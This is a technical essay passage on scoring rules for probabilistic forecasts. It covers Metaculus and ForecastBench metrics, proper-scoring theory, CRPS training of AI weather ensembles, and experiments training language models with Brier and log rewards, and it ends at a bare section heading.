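Metaculus's *baseline score* uses 50% as its reference on yes-or-no questions. It rescales the log score so that 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100, which gives

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast earns 68 points if it is right and loses 132 if it is wrong. Divided by 100, the average is a skill score for the log score, with a constant 50% as the reference. Metaculus calls this reference "pretty easy to beat".

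*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes an experiment by Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems. Mantic trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward and tested it on questions from a Metaculus tournament. The model's average baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison. But a forecaster could have earned 22.3 points, more than half of the untrained model's score, without reading any of the questions, by always answering 18.8%, the share of yes answers among similar questions in the previous tournament.

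Mantic doesn't give skill against that constant, but we can calculate it from its scores. Perfect foresight earns 100 points, which is 77.7 more than the constant. The untrained model scored 16.3 points more than the constant, and the trained model scored 23.5 more. Dividing these gains by 77.7 gives skills of about 21% and 30%.

The constant came from an earlier period, as Clayton would have wanted. Its score implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved yes. The best constant chosen in hindsight would have scored only about 0.6 points more, so the choice between them hardly matters. The skill figures don't show how much of the improvement came from calibration and how much from resolution. The islands' problem can also arise here, because with one constant for all the questions, a model gets credit for recognising which kinds of event are rare.

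Metaculus also uses a *peer score*, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. An easy question raises everyone's log score, but this shared gain cancels out in the differences. The peer scores on a question add up to zero, so they can be used to compare forecasters but not to tell whether any of them did well. In the rainy town, always saying 30% would earn an average of about 8 points a day against rivals who always said 50%.

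Metaculus runs the major models with a fixed prompt on its AI benchmark, FutureEval, and ranks them by a "skill score" built from these differences. This score isn't a fraction of a reference's loss. Metaculus arbitrarily sets its zero at the performance of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a positive score means only that a model forecasts better than GPT-4o.

FutureEval's comparison with ten professional forecasters is more demanding. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A base-rate forecast probably wouldn't come this close to good human forecasters, so the near-tie is better evidence that the bots' forecasts are informative than a large lead over a constant 50% forecast would be.

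ForecastBench has to compare forecasters who answered different questions, so it adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For questions from prediction markets or forecasting sites, the main leaderboard subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. For questions generated from data series, it fits a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster term and a question term, and uses the question term as the measure of difficulty. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

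In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Against a constant forecast of 50%, these scores give skills of 68% and 60%, which seem close. With the superforecasters as the reference, GPT-4.5's loss was 25% higher.

By July 2026 the gap had likely closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison relies on extrapolating across different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single past period. Good Judgment sells human forecasts,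 so it has a commercial interest in the objection, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Parity with superforecasters doesn't show that either side beats the market. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), points out that ForecastBench's market results already compare forecasts with the market price, because they subtract the market's Brier score. It also works out which score corresponds to matching the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison was slightly unfair to the entries, because it used a price ten days newer than the one in the prompts. But three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price.

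The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The superforecasters' skill score was therefore 67% measured against a constant forecast of 50%, and 17% measured against the market.

Dominus also found that the adjustment favors forecasters who happened to get questions that were hard for the market. When the market's loss on a question is one unit higher, the average forecaster's loss is only about two thirds of a unit higher, so subtracting the whole unit overcorrects. This bias made almost no difference to the superforecasters' result.

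ForecastBench now publishes its results as a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. They first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which is not strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and said that the ranking was unaffected. The leaderboard averages the Brier scores before taking the root, so the order of the forecasters stays the same.

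On this scale, according to Dominus, ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The models given the price typically did slightly worse than the price itself, so a reader who saw only the 68.1 could overestimate their forecasting skill.

The index also changes when the set of questions changes, because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the market questions back to the adjusted score before taking the root. Between April and August 2026, that average rose by 37% and the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024. Their adjusted score, measured against the market on their own questions, stayed the same.

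## Should an outcome reward favour the base rate in theory?

A skill score measures whether a forecaster beat the base rate, but not whether the reward encouraged it to try. The algebra behind Murphy's decomposition shows that the Brier score does encourage this. If an event has probability *q*, a forecaster who reports *q* has an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), and reporting *p* instead adds (*p* − *q*)². A model that has worked out *q* but reports the base rate *b* therefore adds (*q* − *b*)² to its expected penalty. Averaged over all the questions, this addition is the variance of *q* around the base rate, and a calibrated forecaster avoids exactly that much by reporting what it knows. This is why Forecaster B, who said 10% for half the questions and 50% for the rest, beat A's constant 30% by 0.04 per question. Hedging only part of the way toward the base rate adds less, but it still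 makes the expected penalty worse. If the true probability is 20%, reporting 30% adds 0.01 and reporting 25% adds 0.0025.

### Why information pays under every proper rule

The result doesn't depend on the Brier score. For any fixed report, such as 30%, the expected reward plotted against the event's true probability *q* is a straight line, because it is a weighted average of the reward if the event happens and the reward if it doesn't. Each report has its own line, and under a proper rule, the line for an honest report is the highest at each *q*. An honest forecaster's expected reward, *G*(*q*), therefore follows the upper edge of these lines. This edge is a convex curve, which means it never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. For the Brier reward, *G*(*q*) = −*q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest at 50%.

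Suppose a forecaster believes 30% and is about to read a report that will move this belief to either 10% or 50%, with equal chances. Without the report, the expected score is *G*(0.3) = −0.21. With it, the expected score is the average of *G*(0.1) = −0.09 and *G*(0.5) = −0.25, which is −0.17. The report raises the expected score by 0.04 because *G* is convex. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call this gap the information gain and relate it to how curved *G* is around these beliefs. They rely on a theorem, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, that a scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function. Information that can change the forecast therefore raises the expected score under any strictly proper rule. Under the log score, the same report raises it by about 0.10.

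In the early 1980s, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg used this reasoning to compare forecasters. They called calibrated forecaster A more refined than calibrated forecaster B if someone could produce B's forecasts from A's by discarding information, using random numbers if necessary. A's expected score is then at least as good as B's under every proper rule. A climatology forecast is the least refined, since anyone can produce it by ignoring everything except the base rate. Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way because each knows something the other doesn't, and which one scores better can depend on the rule.

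The argument assumes that the question is set for the model, so it doesn't cover a model that picks the answer its confidence refers to. It also assumes that training uses the raw score, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If half of a group says 10% and half says 20%, the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the difference in score. With a true probability of 20%, the event fails to happen four times in five, so the 10% answers score higher and get the +1 four times in five. This pushes the model towards overconfidence, not towards the base rate.

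### An honest but weak incentive

The theoretical gain can be too small to notice. Consider questions on which the true probability is 20% and the base rate is 30%.

| | Chance | Brier score for "20%" | Brier score for "30%" | Gain from saying 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.15 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | +0.05 |

The informed forecast gains 0.01 per question on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the standard error of the average gain over *n* independent questions is 0.08/√*n*. It takes 256 questions for the gain to reach two standard errors, a common rough threshold for telling a real difference from luck. After ten questions, the forecaster who said 30% every time is ahead about a third of the time.

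If the true probability *q* differs from the base rate by *d*, the number of questions required is 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*². With a base rate of 30%, that is about 43 questions when *q* is 60%, but about 8,000 when *q* is 28%. An outcome reward therefore teaches a model to make large departures from the base rate quite well, but small ones very poorly.

Training doesn't have to pass a significance test, because each update is small and the noise gradually cancels out. But the 256 questions must all share whatever feature indicates to the model that the probability is 20%. If one question in fifty has that feature, the training set needs 12,800 questions, more than the roughly 10,000 that Mantic used. Sampling more answers to each question or repeating the same questions doesn't help much, because each question still has only one outcome.

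### When the base rate wins

The base rate can earn the highest reward when a better forecast takes a lot of reasoning, because trainers sometimes subtract a penalty for long answers. If the reasoning needed to find that the probability is 20% adds 0.02 to the penalty, and the better forecast raises the score by only 0.01, the model maximises its reward by skipping the reasoning and answering with the base rate of 30%. The scoring rule is still proper, and 30% is still the model's actual estimate given the reasoning it has done.

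Shortage of data has a similar effect. Imagine a model that recognises a special class of questions and estimates the class's probability from past cases. With *n* cases, the estimate has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, which adds the same amount to the expected Brier score. In the example this is 0.16/*n*, while using the overall base rate instead costs 0.01. With fewer than 16 past cases, the base rate is the better forecast on average, even though it's wrong for the class. (A number between the two can do better than either.)

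Models are also likely to learn the base rate first. If a model starts by answering 50% to everything, moving to 30% improves its score by 0.04 per question, and every training question provides evidence for the change. Moving from 30% to 20% on the special class improves the score by only another 0.01, and only on the few questions in that class. If training stops between these two steps, the model is a climatology forecaster, even though the true probabilities would have scored higher.

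Many trainers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has shifted. The optimal policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose the starting model answers "30%" nine times in ten and "20%" one time in ten, and "20%" has an expected reward 0.01 higher. With β at 0.04, the optimal share of "20%" answers is only 12.5%, up from 10%. With β at 0.001, it is almost 100%. The penalty favours the starting model's answers, whether those are base rates or good forecasts.

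Multiplying the reward by ten would make the length and KL penalties relatively smaller, but it wouldn't help with the noise, which would also grow tenfold.

### Scoring rules that reward effort

If a scoring rule rewards information too little, we could look for a proper rule that rewards it more. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) treat this as an optimisation problem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*. A forecaster starts with a known prior belief and can either report it or make an effort to form a better-informed one. The designer wants to maximise the difference between the expected scores with and without effort. All scores must lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise the designer could widen the difference by multiplying every score by a large number.

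The best rule is a bet at base-rate odds. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, any forecast above 30% earns 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Any forecast below 30% earns 3/7, or about 0.43, if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. A forecaster who knows only the base rate expects 0.3 from either bet. One who believes the chance of rain is 50% expects 0.5 from betting on rain, and one who believes it is 10% expects 0.39 from betting on a dry day. A plot of expected reward against the forecaster's belief is a V with its lowest point at the base rate.

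If effort leads a forecaster to 10% or 50% with equal chances, it raises the expected reward by 0.143 under this V-shaped rule and by 0.04 under the Brier score. If effort leads only to 20% or 40%, the gains are 0.071 and 0.01. Halving the distance from the base rate thus halves the gain under the V-shaped rule but divides the gain under the Brier score by four. The V-shaped rule also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. If a forecast of exactly 30% receives the average of the two bets, a forecaster who knows that the probability is 20% leads one who answers 30% by two standard errors after about 64 questions, compared with about 256 under the Brier score.

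The drawback of this rule is that it does not reward precision. Forecasts of 31% and 99% receive the same reward, so a forecaster gains only by finding out which side of the base rate the truth is on. Li and colleagues point out, correctly, that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes honesty the only best policy. But the incentive to give the right number is then tiny as well, so the original weakness returns in another place.

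The designer also has to know the forecaster's prior. If the rule has its lowest point at 30% and the forecaster already believes 5%, research that moves this belief to 1% or 9% earns no extra reward. Li and colleagues show that the Brier score is a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know the prior. Whenever the best tailored rule would reward effort by *c*, the Brier score rewards it by at least *c*², and no single rule can guarantee more than 32*c*². This seems the more relevant result for mixed sets of questions, where each question has its own prior.

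Li and colleagues had peer grading in mind, where students review each other's work on several criteria. They found that adding up separate scores for each criterion can give far too little incentive. A better rule lets students choose, after doing the work, which criterion to be scored on. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) extends the analysis to forecasters who can work on some tasks and neglect others.

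Effort in these models is all or nothing, but a forecaster can often keep gathering information. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that when information arrives over time, the rule that produces the most effort need not be V-shaped. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, presents joint work with Noarov and Weinberg on a simple case of gradual learning. A coin's chance of landing heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The forecaster can flip the coin as often as they like, at a cost of *c* per flip, before forecasting one further flip. The forecast is then scored with a proper rule.

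With no flips, the forecaster predicts 50%. The first flip moves the forecast to one third or two thirds and improves the expected Brier score by 1/36, or about 0.028. If the coin seems roughly fair after ten flips, the next flip improves the expected score by only about 0.0015. With a penalty of 0.03 per flip, the forecaster therefore never flips and predicts 50% for every coin. With a penalty of 0.001, the forecaster flips a fair coin about 13 times, and with a penalty of 0.0001, nearly 50 times.

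When the cost *c* of each flip is low, the number of flips generally grows in proportion to 1/√*c*, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of flips. The error is therefore proportional to the fourth root of *c*, so halving the error requires reducing *c* to a sixteenth of its value or making the reward 16 times larger.

To compare rules fairly, Neyman rescales each one so that an uninformed forecast of 50% earns zero and a perfectly informed forecaster earns 1 on average. For squared error, the best rule is the one that minimises

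∫ √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*G*″(*x*)) d*x*,

taken from 0 to 1, where *G*″ is the curvature of the convex curve. A rule encourages more flips where its curve bends more, and the scaling limits the total amount of bending, so the designer has to decide where to spend it. As a forecaster puts more probability on what actually happens, the reward under the best rule rises almost in a straight line above 50%. Below 50% it falls away faster and faster, without limit as the probability approaches zero, like the log score.

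The log and Brier scores come close to this optimum, with typical errors about 1% and 6% above the minimum, respectively. Chen and Yu, who limit the expected payment and look at the worst case, find the log score optimal for a similar coin and the quadratic score optimal for a broader class of small refinements. So if a model learns a little at a time, switching from the Brier score to another smooth rule would probably change its effort much less than reducing the penalty for reasoning. The analogy is limited because a language model in training doesn't calculate the value of the next flip. Training can reinforce longer reasoning only if the model sometimes reasons for longer and scores better when it does.

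### Blurred weather forecasts

Neyman compares a coin flip to one run in a weather model's *ensemble*, a set of simulations from slightly different starting points. Weather forecasting also has a well-documented case where the reward does favour a vague answer.

A forecaster knows that a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and none on the other, and must give a single figure for each town. Forecasting 20 mm for one town and 0 mm for the other gives a total squared error of zero if the guess is right and 400 + 400 = 800 if it's wrong, or 400 on average. Forecasting 10 mm for both always gives 100 + 100 = 200, so it has the lower average error even though it describes weather that can't happen.

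Squared error always rewards forecasting the conditional mean, the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. The Brier score is also a squared error, but for a yes-or-no event the conditional mean is the probability, which fully describes the event's chances. For an amount of rain, the mean doesn't show whether to expect widespread drizzle or a local downpour. The problem therefore comes from combining squared error with a single-valued answer.

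The first AI weather models were trained on squared error. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) explain in *AIFS-CRPS* that this encourages smoothing because a misplaced storm is penalised twice, once where the model put it and once where it occurred. They work on AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). When they trained it on squared error, its wind maps lost fine detail between the first and tenth days of a forecast. As the position of each weather system becomes less certain, the average over possible positions becomes more blurred.

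Their alternative was to train an ensemble on the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), a proper score for quantities. For an ensemble of *M* forecasts *x*ⱼ and an outcome *y*, it is

CRPS = (1/*M*) Σ |*x*ⱼ − *y*| − (1/2*M*²) Σ Σ |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|,

and lower is better. The first term is the average distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for differences between the forecasts. In either of the two towns, a pair of forecasts of 0 and 20 mm scores 10 − 5 = 5 whatever happens, while two forecasts of 10 mm score 10. The CRPS also equals the Brier score for "no more than *x* mm", added up over every threshold *x*, so it extends the argument about honest probabilities to a whole distribution.

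In training, Lang and colleagues start two or four copies of the model from the same weather, feed each copy different random noise, and score them together against what happened. With so few copies, the ordinary CRPS gives too little credit for spread. A standard correction replaces *M*² with *M*(*M* − 1), but then a pair of forecasts gets a perfect score whenever one of them is exactly right, however wrong the other is. The researchers therefore combined 95% corrected CRPS with 5% ordinary CRPS.

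The resulting ensemble members showed no visible blurring after ten days. They improved most upper-air scores by 5–20% over ECMWF's conventional ensemble, which simulates the physics. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports gains of up to 25% for ECMWF's first operational version. It also reports that the ensemble's spread was too large for many variables, and that the ensemble underestimated the extreme rain of Storm Hans in the Alps in April 2025 by more than the conventional ensemble did, probably in part because its grid was coarser.

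The method has spread quickly. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) lists Google DeepMind's FGN, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and Huracan among the global models that use it. A remaining concern is that the CRPS scores each place separately. In the example, an ensemble with one member that has rain on both towns and another that has rain on neither gets the same score as an ensemble in which every member puts the storm on exactly one town. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) raises this concern, but the single ensemble member inspected in that paper had realistic maps with no observable blurring even 60 days ahead. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) added scores at several spatial scales, which controlled small-scale variability better without reducing forecast skill.

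ECMWF runs a single forecast alongside the ensemble. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the single-forecast model was still trained on squared error in August 2025. ECMWF upgraded both on 12 May 2026, and the ensemble now uses the multi-scale loss. Clare, Hahner and colleagues write in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new single forecasts look somewhat less smooth, but that the gains in realism did not directly improve verification scores.

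Whether sharper maps score better depends on the metric. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares a model trained on squared error with one trained on a loss that preserves local detail. The squared-error model generally had slightly smaller errors at exact locations, especially for rain, but the other model generally did better on a version of the CRPS that also uses the forecasts for neighbouring grid points, and so gives some credit for predicting a storm a few kilometres out of place.

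## What happens when models are trained to forecast real events?

Experiments on real events can show whether outcome rewards teach models to depart from the base rate, if they report resolution or AUROC as well as the Brier score. A model could also improve its Brier score by forecasting the base rate for every question, but its resolution would then fall to zero and its AUROC to 0.5.

### Better scores without a known base rate

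Turtel and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. In a second round, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. Each prompt included headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because a second pass would have let it learn the outcomes. The most accurate version combined seven forecasts per question.

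In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with the log score as the reward. They used 5,120 questions generated from news published before a cutoff date, and a second language model with access to later news determined the outcomes. They then tested the trained model on 500 more questions of this kind and on 293 questions people had written for Metaculus.

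| Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (1,265) | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 26% |
| Metaculus (293) | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 23% |
| Generated from news (500) | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 | 27% |

Neither paper gives the share of test questions that resolved yes, so we can't calculate a skill score, but we can work out which share would make it zero. A climatology forecast, which always gives the base rate *b*, scores *b*(1 − *b*). This equals the trained model's 0.190 on Polymarket when *b* is about 26% or 74%. If fewer than 26% or more than 74% of the questions resolved yes, the climatology forecast would have beaten the model. The last column gives this break-even point for each test.

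The third row is the most worrying. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, later used the same procedure to build a larger set of questions, and 28.5% of its test questions resolved yes. If the share was the same in the earlier test, always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204, and the trained model's skill was only 3%. The constant forecast would also have matched the model's log score of 0.598. So on these questions, training may have done little more than make a badly miscalibrated model about as accurate as the base rate. The trained model wasn't simply forecasting the base rate, though, because its ECE would then have been close to zero. It must have had enough resolution to make up for its remaining miscalibration.

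The reliability term is also at least the square of the ECE, because the average of the squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap. On the generated questions, this minimum fell from 0.030 to 0.004. If the gaps were about equally large in every bin, better calibration accounts for 0.026 of the 0.045 improvement in the Brier score, or a little over half. The same calculation for the Polymarket questions gives 0.004 out of 0.025, which suggests that the 14-billion-parameter model mainly gained resolution. This estimate is rough, because a few bins with large gaps would raise calibration's share. The Polymarket scores also include a fixed loss of 0.25 for every answer without a readable forecast, so a model could also improve by learning to always give a number.

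Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets on Polymarket, buying "yes" whenever the model's probability was above the market price and "no" whenever it was below. Where the price was between 40% and 60%, the trained model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. The model may have had information that traders lacked, but a forecaster who always said 25% would also have made money on these questions if traders generally overestimated the chance of "yes", because it would have bet "no" every time. The untrained model made a profit too, so a comparison with a constant forecast would have been useful.

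Mantic's training gives better evidence of learning about individual questions. It raised gpt-oss-120b's skill against a constant forecast from about 21% to 30%. According to Thinking Machines, search agents gathered information on every question before training started. The model read this information and described several scenarios for when the event might happen, giving each a weight and a probability distribution over dates. A program then calculated the probability that the event would happen before the deadline, and the reward was the Brier score of that probability. Mantic also tried the log score but found training less stable with it.

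When Mantic trained the model without research and scenario tools, its score rose by only 3 points instead of 7. A model can learn the base rate without research, so the larger gain suggests that it learned to use information about the particular question. Mantic removed the research and the tools together, however, so their effects can't be separated. The trained model was also useful alongside others, supplying two of the five forecasts in the best mixture, with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

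### One model, five scoring rules

The study with the known base rate of 28.5% allows a more direct test. Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b separately with each of five strictly proper scoring rules and kept everything else the same. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions covered politics, economics, business, science and sports, with deadlines 7 to 90 days away. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. Each prompt contained summaries of earlier news. In each of 200 training steps, the model made eight forecasts for each of 32 questions.

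The builder covers the site when the forecast chance of rain is above 40%. If the forecast is below 40% and it rains, the builder loses $600 more than covering the site would have cost. If the forecast is above 40% and the night stays dry, the builder wastes $400. Other people have other thresholds. Apart from constants, every proper score for yes-or-no events adds up losses like these over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the five rules differ only in how much weight they give each threshold.

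The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, while the *spherical score*, which divides the probability assigned to what happened by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), gives more weight to the middle. The last two rules take their weights from beta distributions. Beta(8,8) puts nearly all its weight around 50%, and Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities, peaking at 12.5%.

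| Reward | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 9% | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 19% | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 19% | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 18% | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 18% | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 15% | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Turtel and colleagues don't report the skill scores, but they can be calculated by comparing the model's Brier scores with the 0.204 that a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored. The untrained model scored 0.186, only slightly better than the constant forecast. Training with the Brier reward lowered the model's score to 0.165, which roughly doubled its skill.

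The Brier reward improved calibration much more than ranking, halving the ECE but raising AUROC only from 0.725 to 0.751. If the calibration gaps were about equal in every bin, the reliability term fell by about 0.009, and resolution accounts for the remaining 0.012 or so of the 0.021 improvement in Brier score. If the gaps were uneven, calibration would account for a larger share. None of the five trained models fell back on predicting the base rate, since all of them ranked the questions better than the untrained model did.

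Beta(8,8) is strictly proper, but it had the worst calibration of the five, probably because it gives forecasts of 5% and 15% almost the same score. Many of the right forecasts are in that range, since most of these events didn't happen.

The small differences between the other rules may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward, changing only the random seed. The average AUROC was 0.7395 for both rewards, and the average Brier score was slightly better with the log reward (0.1651 vs. 0.1662). The three AUROCs under the Brier reward were 0.733, 0.733 and 0.752, so the 0.751 in the main experiment was probably lucky. The log reward still produced better calibration, with an average ECE of 0.043 compared with 0.066.

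### Bias, information and noise

The researchers also used a 2021 method by Tetlock, Ville Satopää and others that divides differences in expected Brier score into three parts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance on half the days and a 50% chance on the other half, and both probabilities are right.

- *Bias* is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Adding 10 points to every forecast worsens the Brier score by 0.01.
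- *Noise* is variation that has nothing to do with the outcomes. Adding or subtracting 10 points at random also worsens the score by 0.01.
- *Information* is variation that goes with the outcomes. If the forecaster finds a sign that separates the 50% days into equal numbers of 30% days and 70% days, the score improves by 0.02.

Either the bias or the noise in this example would raise Murphy's reliability term by 0.01, so the term can't be used to tell them apart. The difference matters because averaging several forecasts of the same event removes noise but not bias. To separate bias, information and noise, the method assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity determines whether each event happens. The forecaster sees a signal that may be shifted (bias), may vary together with the hidden quantity (information), and may vary independently of it (noise). The method estimates these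 three properties from the forecasts and outcomes, then calculates how much each contributed to the change in expected Brier score.

If training led a model to forecast the base rate for every question, the model would lose its bias and noise but also its information, so the information column below would be negative. Each figure is a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and positive figures are improvements.

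| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The information contribution was positive under every rule and largest under the Brier reward. The log reward reduced noise the most. Reduced bias contributed the most, or tied for the most, in every row. The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one, so much of what they learned was that most events in such questions don't happen. They used this base rate to correct the general level of their forecasts, and still distinguished between questions.

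In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models again had more information than the log-trained ones, but also more noise and more bias. This may explain why their AUROCs were equal, because noise worsens a ranking that better information would improve. In the main experiment, taking the median of five forecasts raised AUROC by 0.020 for the Brier-trained model and by 0.011 for the log-trained one, as we would expect if the Brier-trained model had more noise to remove.

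The rewards also changed how much the models wrote. The log-trained model's answers averaged 454 tokens (words or parts of words), the Brier-trained model's 1,089 and the Beta(8,8) model's 2,692. The two models with the longest answers also gained the most information. More reasoning may have helped, but with only five models and one main run of each, the pattern could be a coincidence. The estimates depend on the assumed normal distributions, and the experiment covers only one base model and one kind of question.

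### Judging evidence in biology

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports the reliability and resolution terms themselves. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training questions about biological hypotheses that researchers have already tested. They cover whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, whether such a line depends on a gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant influences a trait. The model reads up to 16 related experimental results, but not the result of the direct test, and gives the probability that the data support the hypothesis.

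Half or very nearly half of the hypotheses in each domain are true, and always answering 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and called the trained versions Ibis0. They trained two versions by reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, one that gives its probability immediately and one that reasons first. They trained a third, the classifier, by ordinary supervised learning on the log score, and it outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text.

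| Model | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | −33% | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | −19% | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | −15% | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −11% | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 23% | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.773 |
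| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 17% | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 29% | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.820 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were good at ranking hypotheses, yet both scored worse than a constant 50%. Their reliability terms were larger than their resolution terms, as with the forecaster who knew a lot but exaggerated. Perfect recalibration, which changes the stated probabilities without adding information, would have brought Claude Opus 5's score to about 0.20, close to the scores of the trained models that write their probabilities.

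Those numbers were mostly too low, and the benchmark's design may partly explain why. Only about 9% of the original drug measurements show a significant effect, and only 9.7% of pairs of genes and cell lines show a dependency, but the researchers selected hypotheses so that half were true. A model whose estimates reflect how rare such effects are will start from a low probability and look underconfident. Consistent with this, both frontier models did best on genetic variants, where most results in the original catalogue are significant. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 there and beat the constant. Telling the models to assume a prior of 50% improved calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the unusual base rate can't explain the whole problem.

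Training improved both calibration and resolution. For the version that answers immediately, the Brier score fell by 0.140. Better calibration accounted for about 0.108 of that, over three quarters, and better resolution for about 0.033, though resolution still more than doubled. Igoe and colleagues got close to the trained models' calibration by using known outcomes to fit a simple curve to the probabilities, but unlike training, this couldn't improve the ranking.

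The version that reasons first did slightly worse than the one that answers immediately. But it also had fewer answers per question in training and came from an earlier training step, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning hurts performance.

A model playing safe would barely change its forecast in response to new evidence, so the researchers also revealed the experimental results one at a time. They compared how far each result moved the model's odds with how far it should have moved them, given how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. For the model that answers immediately, the updates were about eight times too large before training and nearly the right size after reinforcement learning. The trained model left its probability unchanged after 68% of the new results, but it wasn't necessarily hedging. In the drug domain, for example, most results are inconclusive, and models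 that write their probabilities tend to repeat the same few numbers.

The forecasts were also useful for choosing experiments. One system used the classifier's probabilities to calculate which experiment's result would most reduce its uncertainty. Its first choice yielded 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 bits when a language model picked the experiment directly. The trained model that answers immediately was no better than other models at picking an experiment directly.

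### Calibration transfers, but knowledge doesn't

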